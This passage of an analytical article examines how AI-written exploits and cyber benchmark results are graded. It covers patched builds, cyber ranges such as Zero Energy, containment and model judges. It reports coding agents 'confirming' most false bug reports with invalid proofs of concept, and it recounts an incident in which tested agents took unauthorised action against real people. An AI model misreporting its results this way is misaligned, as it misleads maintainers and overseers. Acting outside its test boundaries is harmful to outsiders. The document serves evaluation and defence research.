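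share of successes that are real = (sensitivity × real share) / (sensitivity × real share + (1 − specificity) × unreal share)

If half the attempts are real, this gives (0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5), or 52%. If a tenth are real, it gives (0.60 × 0.1) / (0.60 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.9), or 11%. The message adds almost nothing, because the probabilities without it would be 50% and 10%.

These rates are very uncertain because they come from 30 cases. The 95% confidence intervals run from 31% to 83% for sensitivity and from 26% to 66% for specificity. If half the attempts were real, and both rates were at the lower ends of their intervals, a reported success would be right 30% of the time. At the upper ends, it would be right 71% of the time. All 30 cases had also produced some kind of signal. A script would presumably reject a PoC that did nothing, so its specificity over all attempts should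 be higher.

The patched builds are an imperfect standard too. For some old systems, the package source contained no fix, so the supposedly patched software may still have had the flaw. A PoC that really exploited the flaw would then work on both builds, and its success would look false. Chen, the preprint's only author, calls the results exploratory and warns against applying the rates beyond this one main collection. The individual failures are stronger evidence than the percentages, since a PoC that crashes every version of OpenSSL clearly doesn't demonstrate a flaw in one of them.

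A test run can also report failure when the attack worked. For Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, Chen reports that the attack code ran, but the script recorded a failure because it was waiting for a file that the attack never created. Chen also tried one official solution from CVE-Bench, and it did not satisfy the benchmark's own grader.

### Agents that confirm false reports

A maintainer could use PoCs to sort bug reports, accepting those whose bug an agent can trigger and rejecting the rest. This works only if the agent admits when it fails. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do, using 96 true and 96 false reports about large projects such as Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. Not all of the bugs were security flaws. For each report, the agents had to write a PoC or declare that none was possible, and the researchers checked every PoC by hand.

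| Agent | False reports "confirmed" with a PoC | True reports with a valid PoC | True reports with an invalid PoC | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 92 | 43 | 51 | 2 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 82 | 47 | 40 | 9 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 14 | 62 | 6 | 28 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 4 | 61 | 2 | 33 |

When used alone, Claude Code produced a PoC for 96% of the false reports and Codex did so for 85%. Of the 186 PoCs Claude Code produced in total, 43 (23%) were valid. The researchers marked a PoC invalid if, for instance, it imitated the project without running the faulty code, as some PoCs did in Gezgin and colleagues' study.

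Zhao and colleagues' system, AnyPoC, divides the work among several agents. An analyzer checks the bug report against the source code. If the report passes, a generator writes the PoC, runs it and saves the output. A checker then decides which signal would demonstrate the bug, copies the PoC into a fresh workspace and runs it again. The checker can't see the generator's reasoning and is told to rely on its own run over the saved output. With Claude Code, this raised the share of valid PoCs from 23% to 76% (62 of 82).

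Most of the improvement on false reports came from reading them critically before anyone wrote a PoC. Averaged over AnyPoC's two versions, the analyzer rejected 62.5 false reports, the generator 18, and the checker, which reruns the PoC, 6.5. The checker's rejections still matter because each was a false report that already had a PoC attached.

The test favours AnyPoC somewhat, because the researchers drew half of the false reports from ones that AnyPoC had already rejected. The other half, 48 reports, came from the projects' public bug trackers. Of these, AnyPoC rejected 40 with Claude Code and 47 with Codex, while the plain agents rejected 3 and 8 respectively, so the selection explains little of the difference. The gain in valid PoCs is less certain, since on true reports from the bug trackers AnyPoC with Codex produced 26 and plain Codex produced 24. AnyPoC also rejected about three in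 ten true reports overall, which may be too many for a maintainer worried about missed vulnerabilities.

Agents also failed to confirm their own exploits reliably in the test by Oke and colleagues, where only 42% of the exploits they reported were real. The agents had started from places in the code that CodeQL and another detector had flagged, and about half of those flags were correct. Letting the agents confirm their own work therefore made the results no more reliable than the original flags.

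Another approach is to have a second agent criticise the test itself. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds vulnerable software, writes an exploit and then writes a verifier, a program that decides whether the exploit worked. Critic agents review each part, so the developer agents can fix a weak verifier before the system relies on it. A critic might notice, for example, that a verifier prints success regardless of the result. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities, as measured by its verifiers, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The critics are also language models and may miss the same mistakes as the developers, so some of the 428 may be false successes.

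### When a real crash gets the wrong grade

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, call offensive success "self-certifying", because a flag, a crash or a working exploit needs no further proof. They contrast it with repair, where blocking one attack doesn't show that the software is safe. The contrast is reasonable, but a crash is weaker evidence than "self-certifying" suggests. The same paper cites a study that found many errors in how proofs of concept were graded.

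*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and agent on 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Firefox's JavaScript engine and V8. The agents knew the type of flaw and which source files to inspect, but had no PoC. The researchers reviewed the results manually and found that the agents had reproduced the assigned flaw 464 times. Adding up the published results for each model shows how two simple rules would have graded the same work.

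| Rule | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable build crashes | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| The vulnerable build crashes and the patched build exits cleanly | 289 | 29 | 204 |

The crash-only rule has a precision of 80%. The PoCs it wrongly accepted caused real crashes, but the crashes were in the wrong part of the program or of the wrong type. Adding the patched build raised precision to 90% and lowered recall to 56%.

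In all 204 wrongly rejected cases, the agent had triggered the assigned flaw. On the patched build, some of the PoCs ended with a harmless error instead of a clean exit, and others stopped because the test equipment failed. In one Linux case, the PoC triggered the right memory error, but it also reached a closely related bug that the official patch had left in place. The latest kernel rejected the input safely. According to its developers, CyberGym tolerates a harmless error on the patched build. The rule in the table is stricter, so CyberGym may lose fewer valid PoCs.

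Lee and colleagues therefore run each PoC on the latest version as well. But a fixed rule that accepts a crash if either the patched or the latest version exits cleanly still wrongly accepted a crash 61 times. A clean exit on the latest version shows that a later change removed the crash, but the crash may still have had nothing to do with the assigned flaw. The researchers leave it to a model judge to decide whether the two are related.

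A PoC may also depend on rights that an attacker wouldn't have. In an earlier version of the test, the grader ran every Linux PoC with full administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger. When Lee and colleagues reran those PoCs as an ordinary user, 49 no longer worked. For GPT-5.4, 43 of 46 failed.

### Five controls

These findings support five controls, each aimed at a different error.

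| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Patched build | The effect has a cause other than the claimed flaw, such as a simulated vulnerability or a function that crashes in every version |
| Harmless input | The signal appears whatever the attacker sends |
| Fresh environment | The effect comes from an earlier run, the grader's own actions or special preparations by the agent |
| Evidence the agent cannot write | The success message is false, whether by mistake or design |
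| Repeated runs | The effect happened by chance, or the grader gives different verdicts on the same work |

Testing on a patched build and testing with harmless input can't replace each other. In Chen's collection, 14 cases have a clear result for both tests, and five of them failed both. Three passed with harmless input but failed on the patched build, and two did the reverse. Four passed both, but in two of those the signal did not match what the vulnerability should cause. A grader therefore also needs to write down the expected effect before the test. The harmless input and the expected effect matter more when a newly discovered flaw has no patched build.

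A fresh environment protects against changes made by the grader as well as those made by the agent. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a general agent benchmark whose grader worked out the correct result by running a reference solution in the agent's own environment, and never restored the environment afterwards. If the test program graded the work after the session had ended, it checked the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The study proposes simple tests for such faults: grading must leave the agent's work unchanged, two gradings of the same work must agree, and the order in which cases are graded must not affect the results.

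A grader can guard against forged results by judging success outside the environment that the agent controls. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes a design in which a trusted program receives values from that environment and compares them with hidden answers, so a forged report that all tests passed has no effect. The design treats any error inside the environment as a failure. An agent therefore can't use an error to avoid failing, but a real success may also be marked as a failure. The design also can't correct a badly chosen test for success, such as CVE-Bench's original search for a pause command in the database log.

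Automatic verdicts can be very reliable when the agent doesn't control the evidence. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents introduce vulnerabilities, and the benchmark supplies the proof-of-concept attacks that are run against their code. The researchers selected 100 positive verdicts, reran the attacks by hand on freshly installed software and confirmed all 100. If 3% of all positive verdicts were false, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of that size. The sample covered the five most common types of weakness, so the result may not hold for rarer ones.

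Repeating the test matters most when an effect is irregular. Suppose a crash unrelated to the claimed flaw happens in half of all runs on either build. With one run on each, the patched-version check wrongly accepts it 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the patched build must run four times without crashing, the figure drops to about 3% (0.5 × 0.5⁴). Lee and colleagues use a similar rule with up to three runs on each build, in which a single crash counts but a harmless result counts only if every run is harmless.

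Asking the agent to judge the reports again helps much less. When Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Code a second time on all 192 bug reports, half of which were false, it rejected 12, up from 6 the first time.

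## How much does the test environment limit what a run can show?

Patched builds, harmless inputs and repeated runs all depend on the test target behaving like the systems an attacker would face. Environment fidelity is how closely the target matches those systems. If fidelity is poor, an attack may succeed only because the target lacks protections that real systems have. A sound attack may also fail because the target was built or configured wrongly. Running every Linux PoC with administrator rights, as an early version of SEC-bench Pro did, produces false successes, while a missing library produces false failures.

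### Switching the protections back on

ExploitGym's main results come from targets with protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated every successful task with standard protections on. For ordinary programs, these protections were randomised memory addresses and a secret value in memory that reveals certain overwrites before they do harm. For V8, they were randomised addresses and the V8 sandbox. For the Linux kernel, they were a randomised kernel location in memory and limits on user namespaces, which are separate areas where an ordinary user's program can hold extra privileges.

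| Target | Mythos Preview, protections off → on | GPT-5.5, protections off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 (23% remained) | 71 → 10 (14%) |
| V8 | 38 → 17 (45%) | 27 → 3 (11%) |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 (25%) | 22 → 8 (36%) |
| Total | 157 → 45 (29%) | 120 → 21 (18%) |

With the protections on, GPT-5.4 kept 3 of its 54 successes, and the other four models lost all 38 of theirs. The protections also widened the gap between the two best models. Mythos Preview then had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 remained ahead on the kernel.

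The researchers repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved, so these counts leave out any others it might have solved on a second attempt, even with protections on. Chance could also have lowered the counts, because each result comes from a single attempt and some successes might have disappeared in a repeat without any protections. Repeating the same tasks with protections off would show how many successes disappear this way.

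The counts also show only the combined effect of the protections on each target, which matters most for the kernel. If an ordinary user can't create a user namespace, the attack may be unable to reach the faulty code, in which case it fails at the second step of the ladder of claims. Linux systems differ in whether they allow this, so the same flaw may be dangerous on only some servers.

Even with protections on, the targets are simpler than the software people use. The V8 tasks run the JavaScript engine by itself, without the rest of the browser. Many of the ordinary programs receive their input through a fuzzing entry point, a small program that passes data straight to one part of the software. In a finished product, an outsider may have no way to send data to that part. Lee and Brumley object that such entry points don't test the route an attacker would take through a browser, and that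 switching off V8's sandbox changes which ability a benchmark measures. ExploitGym's repeated runs partly answer the objection about the sandbox, but not the one about entry points. ExploitBench keeps the sandbox on, but it too runs V8 outside a complete browser.

### A firewall in front of the target

Defences can also sit outside the vulnerable program. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts web applications with known flaws behind web application firewalls, which inspect incoming requests and block those that look like attacks. Each of its three firewall scenarios uses the latest stable version of a different open-source firewall. The firewalls had no publicly known vulnerabilities, so an agent had to find a new way past them. Seven models had up to five attempts at each scenario, and none succeeded.

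The result applies only to the seven models tested, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini and date from 2025 or earlier. The three scenarios are also too few to show how well firewalls protect web applications in general. As in ExploitGym, partial progress earns no credit.

Most benchmarks give the agent a target that is certain to be vulnerable, but a real attacker wouldn't know which machines are vulnerable. In some PACEbench scenarios, vulnerable machines share a network with fully patched ones running common software such as WordPress, and the agent has to work out which to attack. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that the models did much worse in these larger networks than against single machines. A benchmark that points the agent at the right machine therefore leaves out a large part of an attacker's work.

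### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a series of steps across several machines. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, built two ranges that it used in early 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

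The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. A slow, careful intrusion and a noisy one could therefore earn the same score. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says the test can't show whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

By May, Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. In July, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts.

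AISI's next major test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences, which Help Net Security describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI published the results in December. It built the network with the security company SpecterOps and didn't plant a route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. It signs or encrypts internal traffic, reserves a special workstation for administrators and runs endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual machines for signs of attack.

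The agent started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. As proof, it had to recover protected password data for the section's main administrator account, which served as a flag. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

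| Test | Defences present | Response to an intrusion | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACEbench, defended scenarios | Web application firewall | The firewall blocks suspicious requests | No successes |
| The Last Ones | No defensive tools | None, and no penalty for raising an alarm | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened settings and endpoint protection | Automated protection only | 12 of 12 runs |

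Zero Energy still had no security team, and no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI also switched off a group of Windows security features that rely on virtualisation, because they did not work well inside the virtual machines it used to run the network. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets, so it is relevant to an agent that has to obtain an administrator's password data.

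A configuration error in the range's router also made the task easier, because the models could reach internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer systems. Configuration errors can therefore cause false successes as well as false failures. The runs are good evidence of what the Astra models can do from inside such a network without login details, but they don't show that the models could have got in. AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models from starting positions inside and outside it.

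In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The results also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test had no Credential Guard or security team, which is little reassurance to an organisation that has neither. A test range may be too easy to represent a bank but too hard to represent a small company, so its realism depends on which kind of victim the grader has in mind.

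Unlike real networks, Zero Energy had no cloud services, users or old, half-forgotten systems of the kind that build up in large organisations. Old systems may give an attacker extra ways in, while an alert employee may notice something odd. Without testing these features, a grader can't tell whether leaving them out made the simulated network easier or harder to attack overall.

The April 2026 study *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* proposes using AI agents as an active defence instead of employing a security team for every run. These agents monitor the network, strengthen it and respond to intrusions while another agent attacks. The researchers run the same scenarios with and without the defenders, so any difference in results can be traced to the defence. Without defenders, the attacking agents succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario.

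An AI defender also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a newer model replaces it, the range becomes harder even though its machines haven't changed. A benchmark would need to keep the same defender to show whether attackers are improving, but to estimate the risk to real organisations, it would need a defender similar to the ones they use.

### When a sound attack fails

Human experts also struggle to recreate the conditions under which a known attack works. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two groups of researchers tried to reproduce each of 150 randomly selected vulnerabilities with published proofs of concept (PoCs) and compared their results. Using only the information in the PoC reports, they reproduced 42. When they could also combine several reports, ask language models for help and debug the code, the total rose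 to 118.

A grader who rejected every claim that failed on the first try would have been wrong about at least 76 of the 108 initial failures, or 70%. The environment didn't cause every failure. Many reports left out necessary steps, and the participants sometimes had to rewrite the attack. Still, a failed run shows little unless the grader has checked that the target meets the conditions the attack needs.

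Dang and colleagues attribute 22 of the 32 final failures to problems setting up the environment, but the causes they list cover only 16 of these. Six involved closed-source software they couldn't deploy, eight involved open-source software whose vulnerable version was no longer available, and two required packages that had been withdrawn.

Small differences in software versions can stop an attack even when the flaw is real. One PoC for a well-known Linux flaw produced errors until a language model identified that it needed a different compiler version, which the PoC report had not mentioned. Another PoC depended on an attack framework that conflicted with modern software, and it worked after a language model rewrote it without the framework.

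Published reports often lack the details a grader would need to prevent such failures. The researchers used a program to search about 456,000 PoC reports for these details. About 72% named the platform on which the author tested the PoC, and 82% named the software version. Only 0.8% described how to tell that the vulnerability had been triggered, so a grader would usually have to devise the oracle as well as rebuild the target.

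Benchmark builders face the same difficulties. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt OSS-Fuzz's programs without sanitizers for ExploitGym, they ran into missing dependencies, incompatible build tools and files left over from earlier builds. For V8, they started with 403 candidate vulnerabilities and kept 185 after validation.

Validation removes many false failures, since the researchers confirm that the supplied PoC works before any model attempts the task. But it also skews the benchmark toward flaws that are easy to reproduce, because those that depend on unusual hardware, rare settings or software that is no longer available are more likely to drop out. A model's success rate on the remaining tasks may not apply to the flaws that nobody could reproduce.

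### A crash that only developers would see

A correctly installed program can still behave differently depending on how the grader builds it. Developers often use a debug build, which contains extra internal checks and stops when one fails. Users receive a release build, which usually leaves those checks out so the program runs faster.

A V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited shows how much the test environment matters. The supplied five-line PoC, from an October 2025 report by Google's automated bug-finding service ClusterFuzz, seemed harmless and crashed only the debug build. GPT-5.4's own input made the release build read memory outside the permitted area, and the model developed its exploit from there.

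| Input | Build and protections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original PoC | Debug build | An internal check fails and the program stops |
| Original PoC | Release build | Harmless error message |
| GPT-5.4's exploit | Release build, several protections off | The attacker's code runs |
| GPT-5.4's attack | Release build, protections on | No code execution |

Each result is correct for the conditions in its row, but none is enough to establish whether the flaw is dangerous. A grader who ran the original PoC only on the release build would have dismissed a real memory error. One who used only the debug build would have seen a crash that no user would experience, and might have taken it as evidence of harm. The exploit shows that the flaw can give an attacker control when protections are off. In the last row, the protections stopped GPT-5.4, but they might not stop every attacker.

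It therefore makes sense to find the error with a debug or sanitizer build, then test the attack on a release build with its usual protections. If the proof of concept affects only the debug build, the grader should record that the consequences for users remain unknown.

### Pinning the build

A target that works today may not work next year. Build scripts often install the latest compatible version of each component, so running one again can produce a different program. An exploit might then fail because a component has moved in memory, or a flaw might appear differently. Lee and Brumley write that such drift has made the environments of earlier benchmarks, including CyberGym, hard to rebuild.

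They fix, or "pin", the components of ExploitBench in three ways:

1. They identify the base operating system by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its exact contents. If the contents change, the fingerprint no longer matches.
2. They take additional packages from an archive that preserves the Debian collection of Linux software as it stood on earlier dates, and they always ask for the same date.
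3. They fix V8's source code, its build tools and every component that V8 lists as a requirement to the date of the original experiment.

A later rebuild should then use the same components, matched at least to the day. The benchmark includes nine ready-made builds for each vulnerability. Five are of the flawed version: debug and release builds, each with and without AddressSanitizer, and a build that records which lines run. The other four are the same debug and release builds of the repaired version. The grader always uses these builds, so an agent that damages its own copy of V8 can't cause a false failure. The agent also receives the exact command and settings the grader will use to start the program, so an attack won't fail only because the agent tested it under different settings.

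Pinning makes a result repeatable but not necessarily realistic. If the original environment lacked a protection, every later copy will lack it too. ExploitBench delivers its targets in containers, which normally use the kernel of the machine they run on, so behaviour that depends on the kernel can vary between machines even when the files are pinned. A benchmark that stays the same also becomes less like the software attackers currently face as time passes.

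### Targets that are hard to copy

Pinning requires a copy of the target, and graders can't always get one. ExploitGym doesn't cover Windows, iOS or Android, or the applications that run on them. When a program is closed-source, the grader usually can't build a patched version or add a sanitizer, and the vendor may no longer offer the vulnerable version.

Cloud services are even harder to test, because the provider runs the software, changes it without notice and may forbid attacks on it. Testing is easier for the service's owner. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search for mistakes in a staging version (a separate copy for testing changes) of its own cloud research platform. The models found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI could confirm and fix these problems in its own system, but an outside grader would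 have needed permission to look for them.

The security company Irregular tries to avoid the problem by testing models on real systems. Its benchmark, FrontierCyber, includes phones, databases, hosted services and live networks with their normal defences, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). Irregular doesn't plant flaws in these systems, but it does plant markers that can reveal partial progress, such as an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser shouldn't be able to see which apps are installed, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits.

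A drawback of this realism is that the target keeps changing. An update may remove a flaw or strengthen a defence, and a secret flaw may become public, so that the test measures whether a model can use known information rather than discover the flaw itself. Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the system versions, settings and scoring rules. Failures are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance whether the system contains a flaw that the model could have used.

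Attacks on industrial equipment can also cause physical damage. Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part, so, as AISI points out, the result does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. In tests that Help Net Security reported in May, the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. These successes show that it can carry out the simulated attack. Whether a real plant would be damaged depends on its machinery, safety systems and operators, which a simulation covers only as well as its designers have modelled them.

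Human victims are the hardest part to reproduce. Many intrusions depend on someone opening a file or giving away a password, but Zero Energy had no real users. A grader could write a program that plays an employee, but the grader's choice of how easily that employee is fooled could determine whether the attack succeeds. Testing real people would be more informative, but it requires their consent, and people who know they are being tested may be more suspicious than usual.

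### Realism against containment

The most realistic test would give the agent what an attacker has, including an internet connection and real services. These would also let the agent harm people outside the test, so containment (keeping the agent's actions inside the test) usually requires the grader to remove some of them.

AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This protects outsiders, but the results may understate what an attacker could do by looking up information or downloading tools during an attack. ExploitGym compromises by filtering internet access, which still lets agents download packages and build tools. Graders can also place a substitute for an outside server inside the isolated network, as CVE-Bench does with the outside server it forbids.

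In July 2026, AISI tested agents under much looser conditions. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to learn what they could do if someone misused them. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and an investigation found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, AISI found 19 cases in 10 of the 122 runs it examined.

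AISI contained the incident within about an hour. Information Security Buzz reports that AISI notified the affected users and businesses and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI has also committed to an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is introducing continuous monitoring of agents, tighter network controls and better isolation.

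An oracle that checks only whether the agent captured a flag would not have revealed any of this. Graders therefore need to record activity outside the target even when it doesn't affect the score. The people watching a run also need to be able to stop it quickly, because reading the record a week later is too late to prevent harm.

Containment can make a test more informative. The filter that Wang and colleagues used protected outsiders and also made a captured flag better evidence of skill. Open internet access also makes a run harder to repeat. The grader can preserve the target but not the websites an agent consulted during the attack, so a second run may fail because one of them has changed.

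## What must a model judge still decide, and how reliable is it?

Graders often use a model judge to answer questions that even a realistic, well-contained test leaves open. For example, a captured flag doesn't show which flaw the attack exploited, and if nobody can rebuild the target, there is no effect to observe. The judge's reliability depends largely on what it can check its answer against, which may be a complete record of a run or only a written description.

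### Which vulnerability did the attack use?

In ExploitGym, two model judges decide whether an attack that captured the flag used the assigned vulnerability. The judges are GPT-5.5 running in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, and both get the same instructions. Wang and colleagues give each judge the full record of the run, the attacking model's files, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. This material usually contains the answer. For instance, an exploit that never reaches the faulty function can't have used that vulnerability.

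To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs and resolved their disagreements. They excluded one run that neither could decide. Among the other 58 runs, 30 used the assigned flaw and 28 used another. GPT-5.5 matched the human label on all 58. Opus 4.6 matched on 56, and both of its errors gave credit for an attack on an unrelated flaw. Even with a perfect score on 58 runs, a judge's true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

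The two judges then graded 313 runs and agreed on 294 of them (94%). People decided the other 19. But only the Claude judge, itself an Anthropic model, graded the runs in which Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Those runs produced 262 of the benchmark's 575 captured flags, including all 226 from its top-scoring model.

In the audit, the Claude judge wrongly credited 2 of the 28 attacks on other flaws, or 7%. If it wrongly credited the same share of Mythos Preview's attacks on other flaws, about 5 of that model's 157 successes would be wrong. At 23.5%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 21 would be wrong, leaving Mythos Preview with about 136, still ahead of GPT-5.5's 120. Relying on a single judge therefore makes the exact count less certain but probably doesn't change which model came first.

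### Checking a claim against a crash

Judges also do well when they are given the results of running an input on several versions of the target. In SEC-bench Pro, the judge receives results from the vulnerable, patched and latest versions. Lee and colleagues report that it credited 455 runs, and that the agent had triggered the assigned flaw in 451 of them. The agent had triggered the flaw in 464 runs overall, so the judge's precision was 99.1% and its recall was 97.2%, far better than the fixed rule that compared the vulnerable and patched builds.

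All 17 of the judge's errors were on Linux tasks attempted with Codex. The judge also left 22 Linux cases undecided, because a test run had failed for technical reasons or a closely related crash remained after the repair. The reviewers determined the correct labels by going through the judge's verdicts, so they may have been inclined to agree with them.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a harder test, in which judges were given 30 wrong explanations of real crashes. Ten cited a different defect in the same program file, ten cited a defect in another file, and ten placed the fault at a step that the crash evidence contradicted. Each judge assessed every explanation nine times, in three rounds of three, and the majority verdict decided each round.

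| Judge | Wrong explanations accepted, out of 270 answers | Wrong majority verdicts, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, single answer | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge with tools | 5 | 0 |

Opus 5 made all four of its errors on the same explanation, so repeating the question didn't fully protect against them. Each time the judge with tools accepted a wrong explanation, it pointed to a real defect, but not the one the explanation claimed. The researchers altered only explanations that a judge had already accepted, so the test leaves out crashes that judges find hard to understand.

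A judge can also compare a written finding with the documentation of a known vulnerability, without running anything. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them on 48 and rejected the other two, which were genuine matches. The researchers then checked every match the judge accepted in the study and found one error. They did not check every rejection this way, so the judge may have missed more matches outside the sample.

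*SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, cites a weaker result of 85% agreement between a model judge and careful human readers on a benchmark of fixes for real vulnerabilities.

### Exploitability without a running target

For a newly reported flaw, the judge has no documented answer to compare with. If the target also can't be run, the judge has to decide from the code whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

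A judge's verdict depends on how the question is worded. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge that may read the source code but not run it. The judge marks a report as a true positive only if the flaw is both real and exploitable, and it can also answer that it can't tell. A real flaw that nobody can exploit counts as a false positive, which suits someone looking for attacks but not a maintainer who wants to fix every mistake.

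*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) uses four verdicts: exploitable, exploitable only with certain inputs, a risk in a library that the program doesn't expose to attackers, and not exploitable. If a flaw is judged exploitable and the target can be set up safely, an agent writes a small proof of concept and tests it in an isolated container. This test can catch a flaw wrongly judged exploitable, but it can't catch the opposite error, because flaws judged not exploitable aren't tested.

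In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged the assigned flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed for each task, and exploited only 7 of the 239 flaws that at least one model exploited. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 232 flaws Opus 4.7 had judged unexploitable, but a grader who relied on its early verdicts would probably have dismissed many dangerous flaws.

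*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studies claims by agents attempting ExploitBench that an exploit capability was impossible. GPT-6.1 Terra read 1,097 summaries the agents had written and marked those that made such a claim. It was instructed to record the claim whether or not it was correct, and to ignore statements that a single approach had failed. A judge can identify these claims from the text alone, but the text doesn't show whether the capability really is impossible.

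### What CVSS, EPSS and SSVC estimate

Graders sometimes ask a model for a standard security score instead of a verdict on exploitability. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the most common one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), which privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user must take part (UI). Three describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth, scope, describes whether the attack can affect resources beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component.

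Each answer has a fixed weight. In version 3.1, if the scope doesn't change and there is some impact, the formula is:

- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
- base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The invented function `delete_invoice` lets any visitor delete any customer's invoice. The attack works over the internet, is simple, and needs no login or help from a user, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If the assessor counts the deletions as a high loss of integrity (weight 0.56) and nothing else, the score is 7.5, which is "high". If the assessor counts them as a low loss (0.22), the score is 5.3, or "medium". The code is the same in both cases, and the formula doesn't take into account whether anyone has carried out the attack.

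*Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) explains that CVSS also has metrics that change over a flaw's lifetime and metrics for a particular user's environment. Studies of automatic scoring usually predict only the base metrics, so their scores don't account for extra protections on a particular target.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, uses data about past attacks to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, is a decision tree that leads to a recommended action based on factors such as whether attackers already use the flaw and how much an organization depends on the affected system.

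| System | Question | Answer | What a new working exploit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | How severe is this flaw in general? | Score from 0 to 10 | Normally nothing |
| EPSS | How likely is exploitation in the next 30 days? | Probability | The estimate may rise if the exploit becomes public |
| SSVC | What should this organization do, and how soon? | Recommended action | One of several inputs |

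None of the three assesses a particular exploit. A flaw can have a high CVSS score even if every published exploit for it is broken. If attackers prefer easier targets, a flaw with a reliable exploit may still have a low EPSS probability. *AEAS* (2025), a system that uses language models to assess exploits, comes closer to the grader's question because one of its criteria is whether an exploit achieves its aim or only detects that the flaw is present.

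### How well models assign severity

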